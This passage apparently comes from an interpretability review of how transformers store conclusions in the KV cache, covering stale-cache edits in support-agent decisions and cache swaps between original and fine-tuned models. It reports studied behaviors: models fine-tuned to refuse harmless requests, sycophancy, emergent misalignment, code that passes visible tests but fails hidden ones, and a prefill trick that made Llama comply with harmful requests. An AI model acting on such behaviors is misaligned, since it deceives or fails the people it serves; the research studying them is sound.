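The S-inhibition heads read information written at the second "John", and that information determines where the name mover heads attend. An attribution graph with frozen attention would show the name movers copying "Mary", but not the information about "John" that directed their attention to that token.

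Wang and colleagues tested these connections with path patching, which changes the output of one group of heads only where it enters another group. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the logit margin between the two names was still 87% of its normal size. But removing the name movers reduced the margin by only about 5%, because backup heads took over. So the model may normally use a head even if removing it has little effect.

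For a behavior that crosses tokens, a circuit claim should therefore name the position where the model writes the information and the heads that later read it. Each part needs its own test:

- **The writing position.** Replace the keys and values at this position, in stated layers, and keep the text and all other cached entries fixed. The behavior should change, and the same replacement at neighboring positions should have much less effect.
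- **The reading heads.** Leave the cache as it is and change only what these heads receive from the position. Changing only the keys tests what attracts attention to it, and changing only the values tests what the heads retrieve.

In a third test, the experimenter edits the writing position but holds the outputs of the reading heads at their unedited values, to see whether the edit acts through those heads. If most of the effect disappears, most of it passes through them. If the effect remains, other heads carry it too.

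By this standard, the position where Haiku stores its plan for the couplet is well tested, but what reads the plan from there has not been identified. The evidence for Gemma2 9B covers both, though only for a few couplets. Li tested both in agent prompts, where the stored information is a conclusion about a rule rather than a plan for a word.

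## A policy decision that ignores an edited field

Suppose a model working as a support agent may cancel an order only while its status is pending. The model has processed a prompt that contains this rule and a pending order, and the customer wants to cancel. Before the model answers, the order ships. To save time, an engineer recomputes only the keys and values of the status field, which now reads "shipped", and reuses the rest of the cache. The model still cancels the order.

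Li produced this failure in models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. The model has already combined the status with the rule during prefill, and later tokens store the conclusion in their keys and values. The decision depends mainly on those tokens and very little on the field itself. Many of these tokens are punctuation or parts of the prompt's template. Haiku similarly stores a planned rhyme at a line break.

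### Four caches compared

Li's main comparison uses four caches. Everything before the field is identical in all of them, because earlier tokens can't attend to later ones.

| Cache | Status behind the field's entries | Status behind all later entries |
|---|---|---|
| stale | old | old |
| field-only | new | old |
| full-downstream | new | new |
| oracle | new | new |

The model builds the full-downstream cache by starting with the stale cache and recomputing the field and everything after it. It builds the oracle cache by processing the new prompt from scratch. In every case the decision comes from the last token, which can attend directly to the field in every layer.

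Decision recovery measures how far an edit moves the decision from the stale result toward the oracle result. If $m$ is the logit margin of the new decision ("deny") over the old one ("cancel"), then

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{edited}} - m_{\text{stale}}}{m_{\text{oracle}} - m_{\text{stale}}}$$

Suppose the margin is $-4$ with the stale cache and 6 with the oracle cache. A recovery of 0.005 moves it to $-3.95$, and a recovery of 0.137 moves it to $-2.63$, so the model still cancels in both cases.

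| Model | Field-only recovery | Full-downstream recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $-0.028$ | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.137 | 1.0 |

The 1.0 is mainly a check on the code, since the full-downstream and oracle caches come from the same text and calculations and can differ only by rounding. The field-only column is more informative because the refreshed field has exactly the same keys and values as in the oracle cache, yet they still have little effect.

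Li summarizes the field's contribution as under 1% of the decision, but of these three models, only Gemma fits that figure. Llama moved slightly in the wrong direction, and Mistral's 13.7% is far above 1%. In another test, where the field was part of a stored user profile, refreshing the field in Llama-3.1-70B gave a recovery of 0.55. The evidence supports the weaker claim that later tokens usually matter much more than the field.

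The result also depends on how the model has to use the field. Field-only recovery was between 0.25 and 0.63 when the model only had to repeat an attribute almost word for word, but stayed between $-0.012$ and 0.054 when the answer took two lookup steps or the prompt stated the rule in loose conversational language.

Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, found an even sharper contrast in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts had about 5,000 tokens. In one version, they edited a value and asked for it. Refreshing the value and 32 random later tokens recovered at least 98% of the margin between the new and old answers. In the other version, they edited which of two codes a record used and asked for the record's value. An unchanged table later in the prompt gave the value for each code. The same refresh recovered 8% of the margin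 in Llama and 0.4% in Qwen and Mistral.

### A rule reversed by one word

Later tokens might hold only a copy of the old field. To rule this out, Li kept the field fixed and changed the rule. Under the rule, an agent must escalate a request instead of carrying it out if the account has a certain role. The account's role is always "verified_admin", so the agent should escalate if the rule names "verified_admin" and carry out the request if it names "suspended_user".

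Li then copied keys and values between the two caches. Copying those of the changed word alone had no effect, but copying those of the tokens after it reversed the decision almost exactly. In a separate test, Li ranked the later positions by their individual effect on the decision and copied only the top eight, or eight random ones. The table shows the recovery for each set.

| Model | Changed word | All tokens after it | Eight chosen positions | Eight random positions |
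|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $-0.007$ | 1.004 | 0.78 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-4B | $-0.007$ | 1.009 | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.007 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

In one prompt that Li describes, the strongest positions were the punctuation at the end of the rule and the instruction tokens just before the answer. Gemma and Mistral had a different task, canceling orders, where eight random positions recovered about half of the decision. In those prompts, the conclusion must be present on many tokens and less concentrated on a few delimiters.

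The later tokens could still store only the word that changed in the reversed rule, with the comparison to the field happening at the last token. Li also has evidence against this explanation. Replacing all the later entries with those from a prompt with different inputs but the same conclusion moved the decision by only 2% to 4% of the gap. If that prompt differed in both the field and the rule, entries that stored only the rule's word would not have matched the original field, and the decision should have flipped.

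The tokens might still hold copies of both words, side by side. A difference of averages can separate that from a stored conclusion. Let $f$ and $t$ be $+1$ or $-1$ for the two possible field values and the two possible words in the rule, so that the conclusion is their product. Suppose a token's vector is

$$h = h_0 + f\,a + t\,b + ft\,c$$

The conclusion $ft = +1$ occurs when $(f,t)$ is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. The average over these two cases is $h_0 + c$, and the average over the other two is $h_0 - c$, because the copies $a$ and $b$ cancel within each pair. The difference between the averages is $2c$.

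Li computed such a direction with balanced fields and tested it on scenarios not used to compute it. Injecting it at a single token gave a recovery of 0.22 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. The effect was smaller in Gemma (0.10) and Mistral (0.07) and close to zero in Qwen3-8B. So at least some of what the tokens store is the conclusion itself, though this evidence is weaker than the nearly perfect recoveries in the table.

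In a further control, Li overwrote the later tokens with entries from the opposite conclusion while the field and everything before it still implied the original answer. The decision followed the replacement entries, with a recovery between 0.98 and 1.02 in the two Qwen models and Llama. Another control examined timing in the same three models. A linear probe could read the conclusion from a later token at 31% to 39% of the network's depth, but the decision at the last token took its final direction only at 73% to 77%. The two measurements aren't fully comparable, because a trained probe can detect information that doesn't yet affect the output scores. But the order is what one would expect if the model writes the conclusion first and reads it later, and it also holds in Gemma and Mistral.

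### The heads that write and read the conclusion

A small group of attention heads reads the stored conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, patching the outputs of 12 heads at the last token recovered 78% of the decision. Similar patches recovered 77% in Qwen3-8B, 72% in Gemma and 82% in Mistral, while patching random heads had almost no effect. The strongest heads are in late layers. One in Llama's layer 26 gives 46% of its attention to a token that holds the conclusion.

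The writing is harder to localize. Patching the best writing heads at a single later token recovered only 8% to 28% of the decision, probably because many tokens receive the conclusion. Li therefore compared whole attention and MLP blocks. In the middle layers, attention supplied about 60% of the difference between the two conclusions in Llama, 82% to 92% in Gemma, and 42% to 66% in Qwen3-8B and Mistral. These tests used only 12 prompts per model.

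A stored conclusion can be easy to read but hard to change. Li trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of Llama, which breaks each activation down into a few active features from a set of 16,000. Two of these features separated the two conclusions perfectly. Setting the best one to its value for the opposite conclusion barely changed the decision, and changing the top 30 together recovered 54%. Someone who steered with the best-looking feature would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use this information.

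Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found a similar arrangement for a very different conclusion, the model's confidence in an answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its answer and asked how confident it was. The evidence suggests that the model had already worked out its confidence at the newline right after the answer, rather than when asked.

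Steering the newline changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering the last token before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering the token right after the newline had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues also copied the newline's activation from one question to another. Copying it from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the rating, while copying it from another high-confidence question had much less effect.

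With a short prompt, blocking the last token's attention to the newline changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for a control token. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed no more ratings than the control did. In a longer prompt, blocking attention to the newline had no effect, perhaps because some of the hundred or so tokens in between had passed the information on. Again, a conclusion present on many tokens is hard to remove by intervening on one.

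### Copying a conclusion and recomputing it

Editing a fact after prefill, at the tokens where it entered the prompt, can fail because later tokens already encode a conclusion drawn from it. Timing matters as much as location, because the same edit made during prefill would also have reached the later tokens.

Li found that refreshing the few later tokens that hold the conclusion is an unreliable repair. About four tokens were enough in Qwen3-8B, but 64 were too few in Qwen3-4B.

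Experiments by Mao and colleagues suggest a reason. They ranked later tokens by causal effect and refreshed the top eight in two ways. Copying their entries from the oracle cache recovered 92% to 97% of the answer margin. Recomputing the same eight tokens inside the stale cache recovered 21% in Llama and about 1% in Qwen and Mistral.

Suppose the cache entry for the period at the end of a rule holds the conclusion "cancel". To recompute that entry, the model processes the period again and attends to the words of the rule. Their entries still reflect the old status and may already contain the old conclusion, so the period receives that conclusion again. An entry from the oracle cache doesn't have this problem, because the model computed it from entries that already reflected the new status. Activation patching normally copies entries from such a cache, so it can identify the right tokens without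 showing that recomputing their entries would work.

Recomputing an unbroken stretch of text works much better. When Mao and colleagues recomputed the 32 tokens right after the edit, the margin recovered by 94% to 101%, because the stretch included everything between the edited code and the table. Recomputing 32 delimiter tokens instead recovered 13% in Llama and about 1% in the other models. But when the table was 250 tokens further away, recomputing the unbroken stretch recovered at most 9%.

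Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, saw the same pattern after deleting text. They removed one of two related facts from a cached prompt and asked the model for the values that remained. In Qwen3-8B, they recomputed 2% of the tokens after the deletion, chosen by relevance to the question. Recomputing the most relevant individual tokens gave the right answer in 7.3% of cases, compared with 75.0% for the best single stretch and 89.6% for several relevant passages. The largest of their five models, Qwen3-235B, made fewer errors without repair but still benefited substantially from it.

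How much a cache entry changes is a poor guide to its importance. *PatchKV* (2026) compared cached values before and after an edit in the middle of a prompt. Their cosine similarity was 0.68 to 0.75 near the edit and 0.97 to 0.99 at the end of the prompt. Yet the tokens that govern a decision can be close to the end, where a small difference in direction may determine whether the model chooses "cancel" or "deny". When Li recomputed the 15% of tokens whose entries had changed most, Qwen3-8B made the right decision in only 13% of cases.

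### What a reasoning chain changes

The results so far are for models that answer immediately. When Li let Qwen3-8B reason before deciding, editing only the field worked every time, though the same edit never worked without reasoning.

Li's explanation is that the reasoning chain goes back to the field. In one recorded case, the model reasoned for 249 tokens when it processed the new prompt from scratch and for 926 tokens after a field-only edit, and it chose the right action both times. With the stale cache, it reasoned for 269 tokens and chose the wrong action.

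The exception for word-for-word lookup probably explains why this helps. The model only has to repeat the field to state the status, and refreshing the field is often enough for that. Once "shipped" is part of the reasoning, it is a new token with new keys and values in every layer, and later tokens can apply the rule again. The old conclusion stays in the cache, but the decision no longer depends on it. Blocking the reasoning tokens' attention to the field would test this explanation.

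Reasoning does not always correct the decision when only the field is edited. In tests with stored user profiles, editing only the field and letting the model reason gave the right decision 92% of the time in Qwen3-1.7B and 98% to 100% of the time in the 4B, 14B and 32B models. Llama-3.1-8B did significantly better with a written correction.

Reasoning over inconsistent entries can also take more computation. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Fast to Start, Slow to Finish*, studied caches assembled from separately processed passages. These entries are inconsistent because the passages never attended to one another, whereas in Li's case a fact had changed. With such a cache, three reasoning models were 1.7 to 6.4 times as likely to start a sentence with "Wait" at points where a run with an undamaged cache began a new sentence.

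They also tested existing repairs that recompute up to 20% of the tokens, using 12 combinations of four models and three question sets. Depending on the repair, the models wrote more tokens than with a fully computed cache in 10 or 11 combinations and lost accuracy in 9 to 12, so the longer reasoning made up for only part of the damage.

### Appended corrections

Li's preferred repair keeps the old cache and adds a line near the end of the prompt with the field's new value and a statement that it overrides any earlier one. The table compares this repair with other edits on eight decisions that Qwen3-8B made without reasoning.

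| Edit | Right decisions | Share of the prompt to compute |
|---|---|---|
| refresh the field only | 0% | 0.6% |
| recompute the most changed entries | 13% | 14.5% |
| move the field to the end of the prompt | 100% | 5.2% |
| append a correction | 100% | 12.0% |
| refresh the field and append a correction | 100% | 12.6% |

The correction works because its tokens come after those that hold the old conclusion. The model computes the correction's keys and values in every layer from text that contains the new status, and the last token can attend to them directly. The old conclusion stays in the cache and competes with the correction for attention, and the correction's wording affects how well it works. An aggressive instruction to disregard the earlier conclusion and think again worked less well than simpler wordings.

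Li also compared the correction in the cache, which affects only the conversation that contains it, with changes to the model's weights. ROME, the method from the causal tracing experiments, made the model refuse to cancel the shipped order. But the model also refused to cancel all eight other orders that were still pending, and half of a set of unrelated decisions changed.

Li also tested a harder case than a single correction, using conversations in which the field changed at each of 28 turns and every change added another correction. Keeping the old entries did not become more harmful as corrections accumulated, since the output scores stayed close to those from a full recomputation of the same text. But even with full recomputation, the models made the right decision only 52% to 82% of the time.

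The text alone can cause a model to answer with an outdated value, even when nobody has edited the cache. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that reassigned a variable many times and asked for its current value. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were earlier values of the right variable. In a related set of dialogues, when the model answered with an old value, a probe could usually still find the current one in its activations, so the model had the information but failed to select it. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that in all 39 models tested, earlier values interfered with recall of later ones more than later values interfered with recall of earlier ones.

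Larger models can handle more updates, but they still fail on complicated histories. On logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state for 9 of 40 questions and Claude Opus 4.8 for 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave the current state directly. Newer models may do better.

Guo and colleagues also tried to repair the update inside the cache of a very small model, Pythia-160M. Replacing the update's key with one from a successful run corrected 92.8% of the errors when the question came immediately afterwards, but 8.7% when the rest of the conversation came first, including another mention of the old value. An edit at the right token can therefore work at first and then fail as later tokens add their own entries to the cache.

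### Entries that hold more than their text

If later tokens store conclusions, the same words should have different keys and values depending on which earlier tokens the model could attend to when it processed them. Li tested this with pairs of facts in which one line stated which setting governs a request and another gave that setting's value. When Llama-3.1-8B processed both lines in one block, its decisions agreed with those from a full recomputation 76% of the time. When it processed the same lines in separate blocks and Li joined the caches afterwards, agreement fell to 46%, because the second block had never attended to the first. In Mistral-7B, separating two unrelated facts lowered agreement by only 4 points.

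Facts that don't refer to each other can therefore go into separate caches. Li computed the cache for a long policy on its own, rotated its keys to a new position and inserted it into other prompts. In 12 models, the next-token scores had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.999 with those from a full recomputation.

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues found in *Memento* that this extra content can help a model after the original text is gone. They trained models to summarize each block of their reasoning and then delete the block from the cache. The summary's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block, remain in the cache. When the researchers recomputed these entries from the summaries alone, Qwen3-8B's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. Some of that drop may instead have occurred because the model had trained with the original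 kind of entry and the recomputed ones were unfamiliar.

They also hid a random five-digit passcode in a block and deleted the block. Linear probes could recover the passcode from the keys and values of later summaries well above chance, even seven blocks later, although no summary contained it. This shows that the information survives, but not that the model uses it. Its survival matters for privacy even if the model doesn't use it, and Yu and colleagues warn that a model can answer correctly from a repaired cache that still retains what someone meant to delete.

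## Fine-tuned behaviors moved between models through the cache

A prompt's keys and values depend on its words and on the model's weights. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, changes the weights, so the same text produces different caches before and after it. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) uses this difference to find out where a trained behavior comes from.

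Suppose someone fine-tunes a chat model to answer every question in German. While processing an English question, the model may store something in the cache that later makes it write German. Or the cache may stay much the same as before, and the new weights may produce the German only as the model writes. To test this, an experimenter can have the original model generate an answer from the fine-tuned model's cache. Li's agents stored conclusions drawn from the text of the prompt, but here the prompt doesn't mention German, so any German reply must come from how the fine-tuned weights processed the prompt.

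### One model writing over another's cache

Loos and Eberle used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale, $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. With $r = 32$, as in the main experiments, correcting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 262,000 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. Fine-tuning adds these corrections to the attention and MLP matrices in every layer. A cached key can therefore change because the key matrix changed, because the layers below produce a different residual stream, or for both reasons.

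The two models have the same tokenizer, chat template and cache layout, so either can use the other's cache without conversion. Loos and Eberle call the unmodified model "base", but it is already a chat model, so "original model" is clearer. They let the original model write over the fine-tuned cache, which tests whether that cache is sufficient for the behavior. They also let the fine-tuned model write over the original cache, which tests whether it relies on its own. In both directions, they varied how much of the cache came from the other model:

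| Level | Earlier prompt tokens | Last prompt token | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt minus one | other model | writing model | writing model |
| prompt | other model | other model | writing model |
| all | other model | other model | other model |

The writing model chooses every word at all three levels. It processes the last prompt token itself to choose the first word of the answer, and the other model's keys and values for that token replace its own only afterward. The first word therefore has the same probabilities at every level, and the levels can differ only from the second word on.

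The experiments covered Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, each fine-tuned separately on 12 tasks:

- Four response conventions: replying in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks for only the final number.
- Four dispositions: sycophancy, measured as endorsing a user's false claims, and three versions of emergent misalignment.
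- Four skills: turning shipping records into the data format JSON, parsing English requests into trees of labels, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that follows training on narrow harmful data. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, credit its discovery to Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on insecure code and got malicious answers to unrelated questions. Loos and Eberle trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, then asked them open-ended questions about other topics.

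Each task had 43 to 150 test prompts with 20 sampled answers per prompt, so each rate is based on 860 to 3,000 answers. Scoring used a language model for the dispositions and fixed rules for everything else.

### Habits transfer and new skills mostly don't

With adapters of rank 16 or more, the original Qwen2.5 replied in German 94% to 99% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, even though it processed the last prompt token itself. When the fine-tuned model used the original model's cache, it answered in English instead of German, even though it used its new weights for every word of the answer.

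Emergent misalignment is rarer and moved less completely. After medical training, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none with its own cache and 4.8% with the fine-tuned cache at all tokens, about two thirds of the fine-tuned model's rate. Loos and Eberle sort the behaviors into four groups:

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its own cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't rely on it |
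|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned cache is sufficient** | German, refusal, lowercase, step-by-step reasoning on Qwen, misalignment, sycophancy | step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
| **Fine-tuned cache is insufficient** | misalignment on Qwen when the last prompt token is left out | JSON, semantic parsing, Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation |

Most behaviors fall on the diagonal from the upper left to the lower right, so a cache that could produce a behavior was usually also necessary for it. The boundaries between categories are rough, though. Lowercase writing reached only about 48% in the original Qwen2.5 and also moved only partway in the other direction. The original Llama already reasoned step by step at a noticeable rate, so the position of step-by-step reasoning in the table is weak evidence that the cache and the weights each suffice. The cache also carried some of the pronunciation skill.

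Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA training acts like learned steering, writing something into the prompt's cache entries that activates a behavior the original model can already produce. All four conventions fit this description, because an explicit instruction in the prompt can bring them out about as well as fine-tuning does. The parsing task is different because the model sees its 117 labels for intents and 77 for parts of a request only in training, so a cue to "parse in the usual format" would mean little to a model that never learned the format.

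The words already written in an answer probably help sustain the conventions. Once the original model has written one German word, it is more likely to write another whatever the cache contains, just as forcing a reply to begin with "Here" made Llama models comply with harmful requests. A rate near 100% for German therefore doesn't show that the cache influences every word. One misaligned word does much less to make the rest of an answer misaligned, which may be one reason misalignment depends more on how much of the cache comes from the fine-tuned model.

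Swapping cache entries did not damage the text in most tasks. A judge gave answers to the convention and sycophancy tasks an average coherence of 97 to 99 out of 100, about the same as without a swap. The exception was semantic parsing when the fine-tuned model wrote with the original model's entries at all tokens. In that case, 17% of answers in Qwen2.5, 34% in Llama and 41% in Qwen3.5 ended in loops that repeated a label or a closing bracket.

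These loops suggest that calling parsing a behavior "in the weights" is too simple. To close the right number of brackets, the model has to track how many it has opened, and the only record is in the cache entries for its own output. The original model, which was not trained on this notation, computes those entries. JSON extraction also got worse at this level, but still worked when the swap covered only the prompt. Both skills seem to depend on the new weights to write to the cache during the answer as well as to read from it.

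The cache can carry skills if someone trains it to. Loos and Eberle cite work in which a frozen model matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks when trained keys and values were placed before the prompt. Their own result concerns what ordinary fine-tuning writes to the cache, which is much less than the cache could hold.

### The tokens that carry the behavior

To see which tokens matter, Loos and Eberle replaced the cache from the beginning of the prompt up to position $k$ and moved $k$ forward one token at a time. They held the answer's words fixed and compared the next-token probabilities with those of the two unpatched models. If $D_O$ and $D_F$ are the average KL divergences from the original and the fine-tuned model, their score is

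$$s(k) = \frac{D_O(k)}{D_O(k) + D_F(k)}$$

A score of 0 means the patched model gives the same probabilities as the original model, and 1 means it gives the same probabilities as the fine-tuned model. Divergences of 0.6 from the original and 0.2 from the fine-tuned model give a score of 0.75. Divergences of 6 and 2 give the same score, even though the patched model then resembles neither. A high score alone does not prove that the behavior would appear in a freely written answer.

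On Qwen2.5, the scores for German, lowercase, step-by-step reasoning and two kinds of misalignment rose sharply as the patch extended through the system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." The largest jumps came at template markers and at the tokens of the model's name. Extending the patch through the user's question changed little. Including the template tokens between the question and the answer shifted the scores further, by a moderate amount for most conventions and a large amount for the dispositions. Much of this shift came from the last token.

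Qwen3.5 has no system prompt. Almost all of its shift for conventions and dispositions occurred in the nine tokens after the user's text, which end the user's turn and open the assistant's. Up to that point, the original model's score was still between 0.02 and 0.17.

Because these tokens are the same in every training example while the questions vary, fine-tuning can reduce the loss on all examples at once by changing what the model stores there. Li also found conclusions stored at punctuation and template tokens, but those depended on the prompt.

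In the sweep, the writing model itself processes every prompt token after position $k$. Those tokens can attend to the patched entries and store part of what they receive in their own entries. A flat curve over the user's question therefore doesn't prove that the question's entries are unimportant, because patching the system prompt may already have changed them.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, offer a reason why the position matters in practice. They fine-tuned 120 models under 15 system prompts and tested whether each behavior persisted when the system prompt changed. The behaviors included mentioning goblins in every answer and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They then ran each prompt through the fine-tuned model, replacing the residual stream at one layer with the original model's. They did this either at the system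 prompt and the user header or at the assistant header. Each replacement also changes the keys and values those tokens store in the layers above.

For both behaviors, models depended more on the first group of positions when the behavior stayed tied to one system prompt, and more on the assistant header when it spread to other system prompts. If training stores a behavior in the entries for a particular system prompt, removing that prompt removes the behavior, but a behavior stored in the assistant header's entries can carry over because every conversation contains that header. Zhao and colleagues present this difference as a possible mechanism, and the evidence for it is a correlation across models.

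Particular attention heads may bring misalignment to these positions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of the same three kinds of harmful advice. They computed a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers, then ranked heads by how far their fine-tuned outputs moved the last prompt token's layer 23 activation toward that direction. Three heads, one in layer 18 and two in layer 21, ranked in the top five for all three models.

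Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model's heads would produce:

| Harmful training data | No edit | Five selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The figures are shares of misaligned answers to nine prompts, with 16 answers each, so their exact sizes are uncertain. They are not comparable with the 7.2% above because the model, the questions and the definition of misalignment all differ. Because the replacement applied at every token, including those of the answer, the result shows that the heads matter but not whether they act by writing to the prompt's cache entries or by reading from them later. Restricting the replacement to the last prompt token would help distinguish between the two.

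### The last prompt token is in both places

While the model processes the last prompt token, that token's residual stream is the current-token residual, from which the model predicts the first word of the answer. One step later, the token's keys and values are in the cache, and the model can attend to them as it predicts every word from the second on.

It is also a common place to apply a steering vector. Steering there changes more than the present output, because the altered keys and values stay in the cache after the steering stops. Steering a token in the middle of an answer also alters that token's cached keys and values, but there is no particular reason training would make later words attend to it.

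In Loos and Eberle's experiments on dispositions, adding the last token's entries to the patched part of the cache made a substantial difference, even though it could not change the first word's probabilities. The effect must have reached later words through that token's keys and values. On the Qwen models, when the last token was left to the writing model, misalignment required both the fine-tuned weights and the fine-tuned cache entries for the earlier tokens.

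Steering at this token changes the prediction of the first word and the cache entries above the edited layer, while Loos and Eberle's patch changes the entries in all layers but not the first word. If steering this token changes the tone of a whole answer, an experimenter could restore the token's original keys and values after the model generates the first word. If the new tone persists, the first word was enough to set it.

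In Xu's experiment, an edit at the last prompt token left most of the persona in place, probably because later tokens could still attend to the persona's description. A fine-tuned habit has no description in the prompt, so other tokens are less able to make up for the loss of the few that hold it.

### Stronger training makes the cache less necessary

The classification of a behavior can depend on how the model was fine-tuned. Loos and Eberle repeated the German experiment on Qwen2.5 with different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. They also tried full fine-tuning, which updates every weight directly instead of through a low-rank correction. The table shows the share of German replies when the patch leaves out the last prompt token.

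| Training | Fine-tuned model, original cache | Original model, fine-tuned cache |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, $10^{-5}$ | about 0% | 78–97% |
| LoRA, $10^{-4}$ | 64% | 78–97% |
| LoRA, $2 \cdot 10^{-4}$ | 86% | 78–97% |
| full, $2 \cdot 10^{-5}$ | 92% | 72% |
| full, $3 \cdot 10^{-5}$ | 97% | 21% |

The range in the last column covers all the LoRA learning rates. At the lowest rate in the table, the model writes German only when it uses its own cache. At higher rates, either the cache or the weights alone can produce German. With the strongest full fine-tuning, the model writes German almost every time and would look the same to a user as the other models, but its cache carries little of the behavior.

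Full fine-tuning behaved much like LoRA at a learning rate about eight times higher. Updating only the matrices that LoRA adjusts, without the low-rank restriction, gave the same curve as full fine-tuning, so the difference comes from the kind of update rather than from which weights it changes. Adapter rank affected reliance only at a higher learning rate. At $5 \cdot 10^{-5}$, German over the original cache was 10–17% with ranks up to 8 and 65% with rank 512.

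This is probably because small updates to many layers add up most easily at tokens that every example shares, and because a model needs only a weak cue to switch languages. Larger updates can also directly make German likely at each word of the answer. Refusal showed the same pattern as German, and at a LoRA rate of $10^{-4}$ the fine-tuned model still refused in all answers over the original cache. The skills didn't move even at that rate, and the original model couldn't parse or produce the JSON records with the fine-tuned cache.

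In full fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 and Llama, the rate of emergent misalignment was 5% to 8%. With patches limited to the prompt, it fell to at most 1% when the original model used the fine-tuned cache, and to at most 2% when the fine-tuned model used the original cache. So emergent misalignment in these models needed both the fine-tuned cache and the fine-tuned weights. The claim that it is stored in the cache fits the LoRA models at the main learning rate, when enough of the cache is patched, but does not hold in general.

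### A memory of fixed size

Qwen3.5-4B is a hybrid model. Only 8 of its 32 layers keep separate keys and values for every token. The other 24 use gated-delta linear attention, which combines the past into one matrix $S$ per head and updates it at each token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t\, v_t k_t^\top$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ lets old content fade, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the new token updates the matrix. The term in parentheses removes some of what the matrix already holds under the key $k_t$, and the last term stores the value $v_t$ under that key. Attention then multiplies $S_t$ by the query.

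For these layers, Loos and Eberle copied the whole matrix and a small buffer holding the inputs of the last few tokens. As in the two standard transformers, conventions and dispositions mostly transferred and skills mostly didn't, so this difference doesn't depend on storing each token separately.

An edit to the current token can change what earlier tokens stored in a hybrid model's recurrent layers, but not their entries in a standard transformer's cache. In the hybrid, an edit in a lower layer changes $k_t$ and $v_t$ in the recurrent layers above, and these can overwrite part of what was stored. The control theory example in which each edit writes a little into the memory therefore fits these layers better than ordinary attention.

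Behaviors can also move between larger hybrid models this way. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Rasymas (2026) transferred conversation state between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, correcting the recurrent matrices. The receiving models performed as well as when they processed the conversation themselves, apart from 6% refusals inherited from the source model.

### Sharing one cache among several models

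Engineers move caches between models to avoid repeating computation. When several fine-tuned versions of one model work on the same long document, each normally has to process it from the beginning. *DroidSpeak*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, gives the example of agent systems in which different models handle different tasks. Most work on sharing caches between models measures accuracy and speed, and the results vary.

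The 2024 preprint of *DroidSpeak* found large losses in accuracy when one model reused another's entire cache, but only a small subset of layers caused them. The receiving model still did better than the model that produced the cache, which suggests that the receiving model's own weights supplied part of the skill as it answered. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tested a question-answering adapter and an arithmetic adapter on Qwen3-1.7B, using the unadapted model's cache. The first word arrived about 16 times sooner with 8,000 tokens of context, but the experiment was too imprecise to show that quality stayed the same.

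Engineers can also design the training around a shared cache. *ICaRus* freezes the part of the model that writes the cache and trains only the part that predicts words from it. Loos and Eberle report that this matches ordinary fine-tuning on the tasks it was tried on. A model can therefore learn skills without any change to the cache when training prevents such changes.

Sharing a cache can transfer response habits even between very large models. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and Flash-Base, the pretrained model it was made from. The prompt contained a long list of records and an instruction to return only the requested value. Flash-Base usually restated the question instead and scored 0%. When given Flash's cache of the instruction and records, with no change to its weights, it answered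 correctly 91% of the time with a 2,000-token context and 35% of the time with 32,000 tokens.

The cache included the instruction, as processed by an instruction-tuned model, but not the question at the end of the prompt, which Flash-Base processed itself. This is the same pattern as with the conventions. Flash-Base could evidently find a value in the list, and the cache supplied the cue to give it without a preamble.

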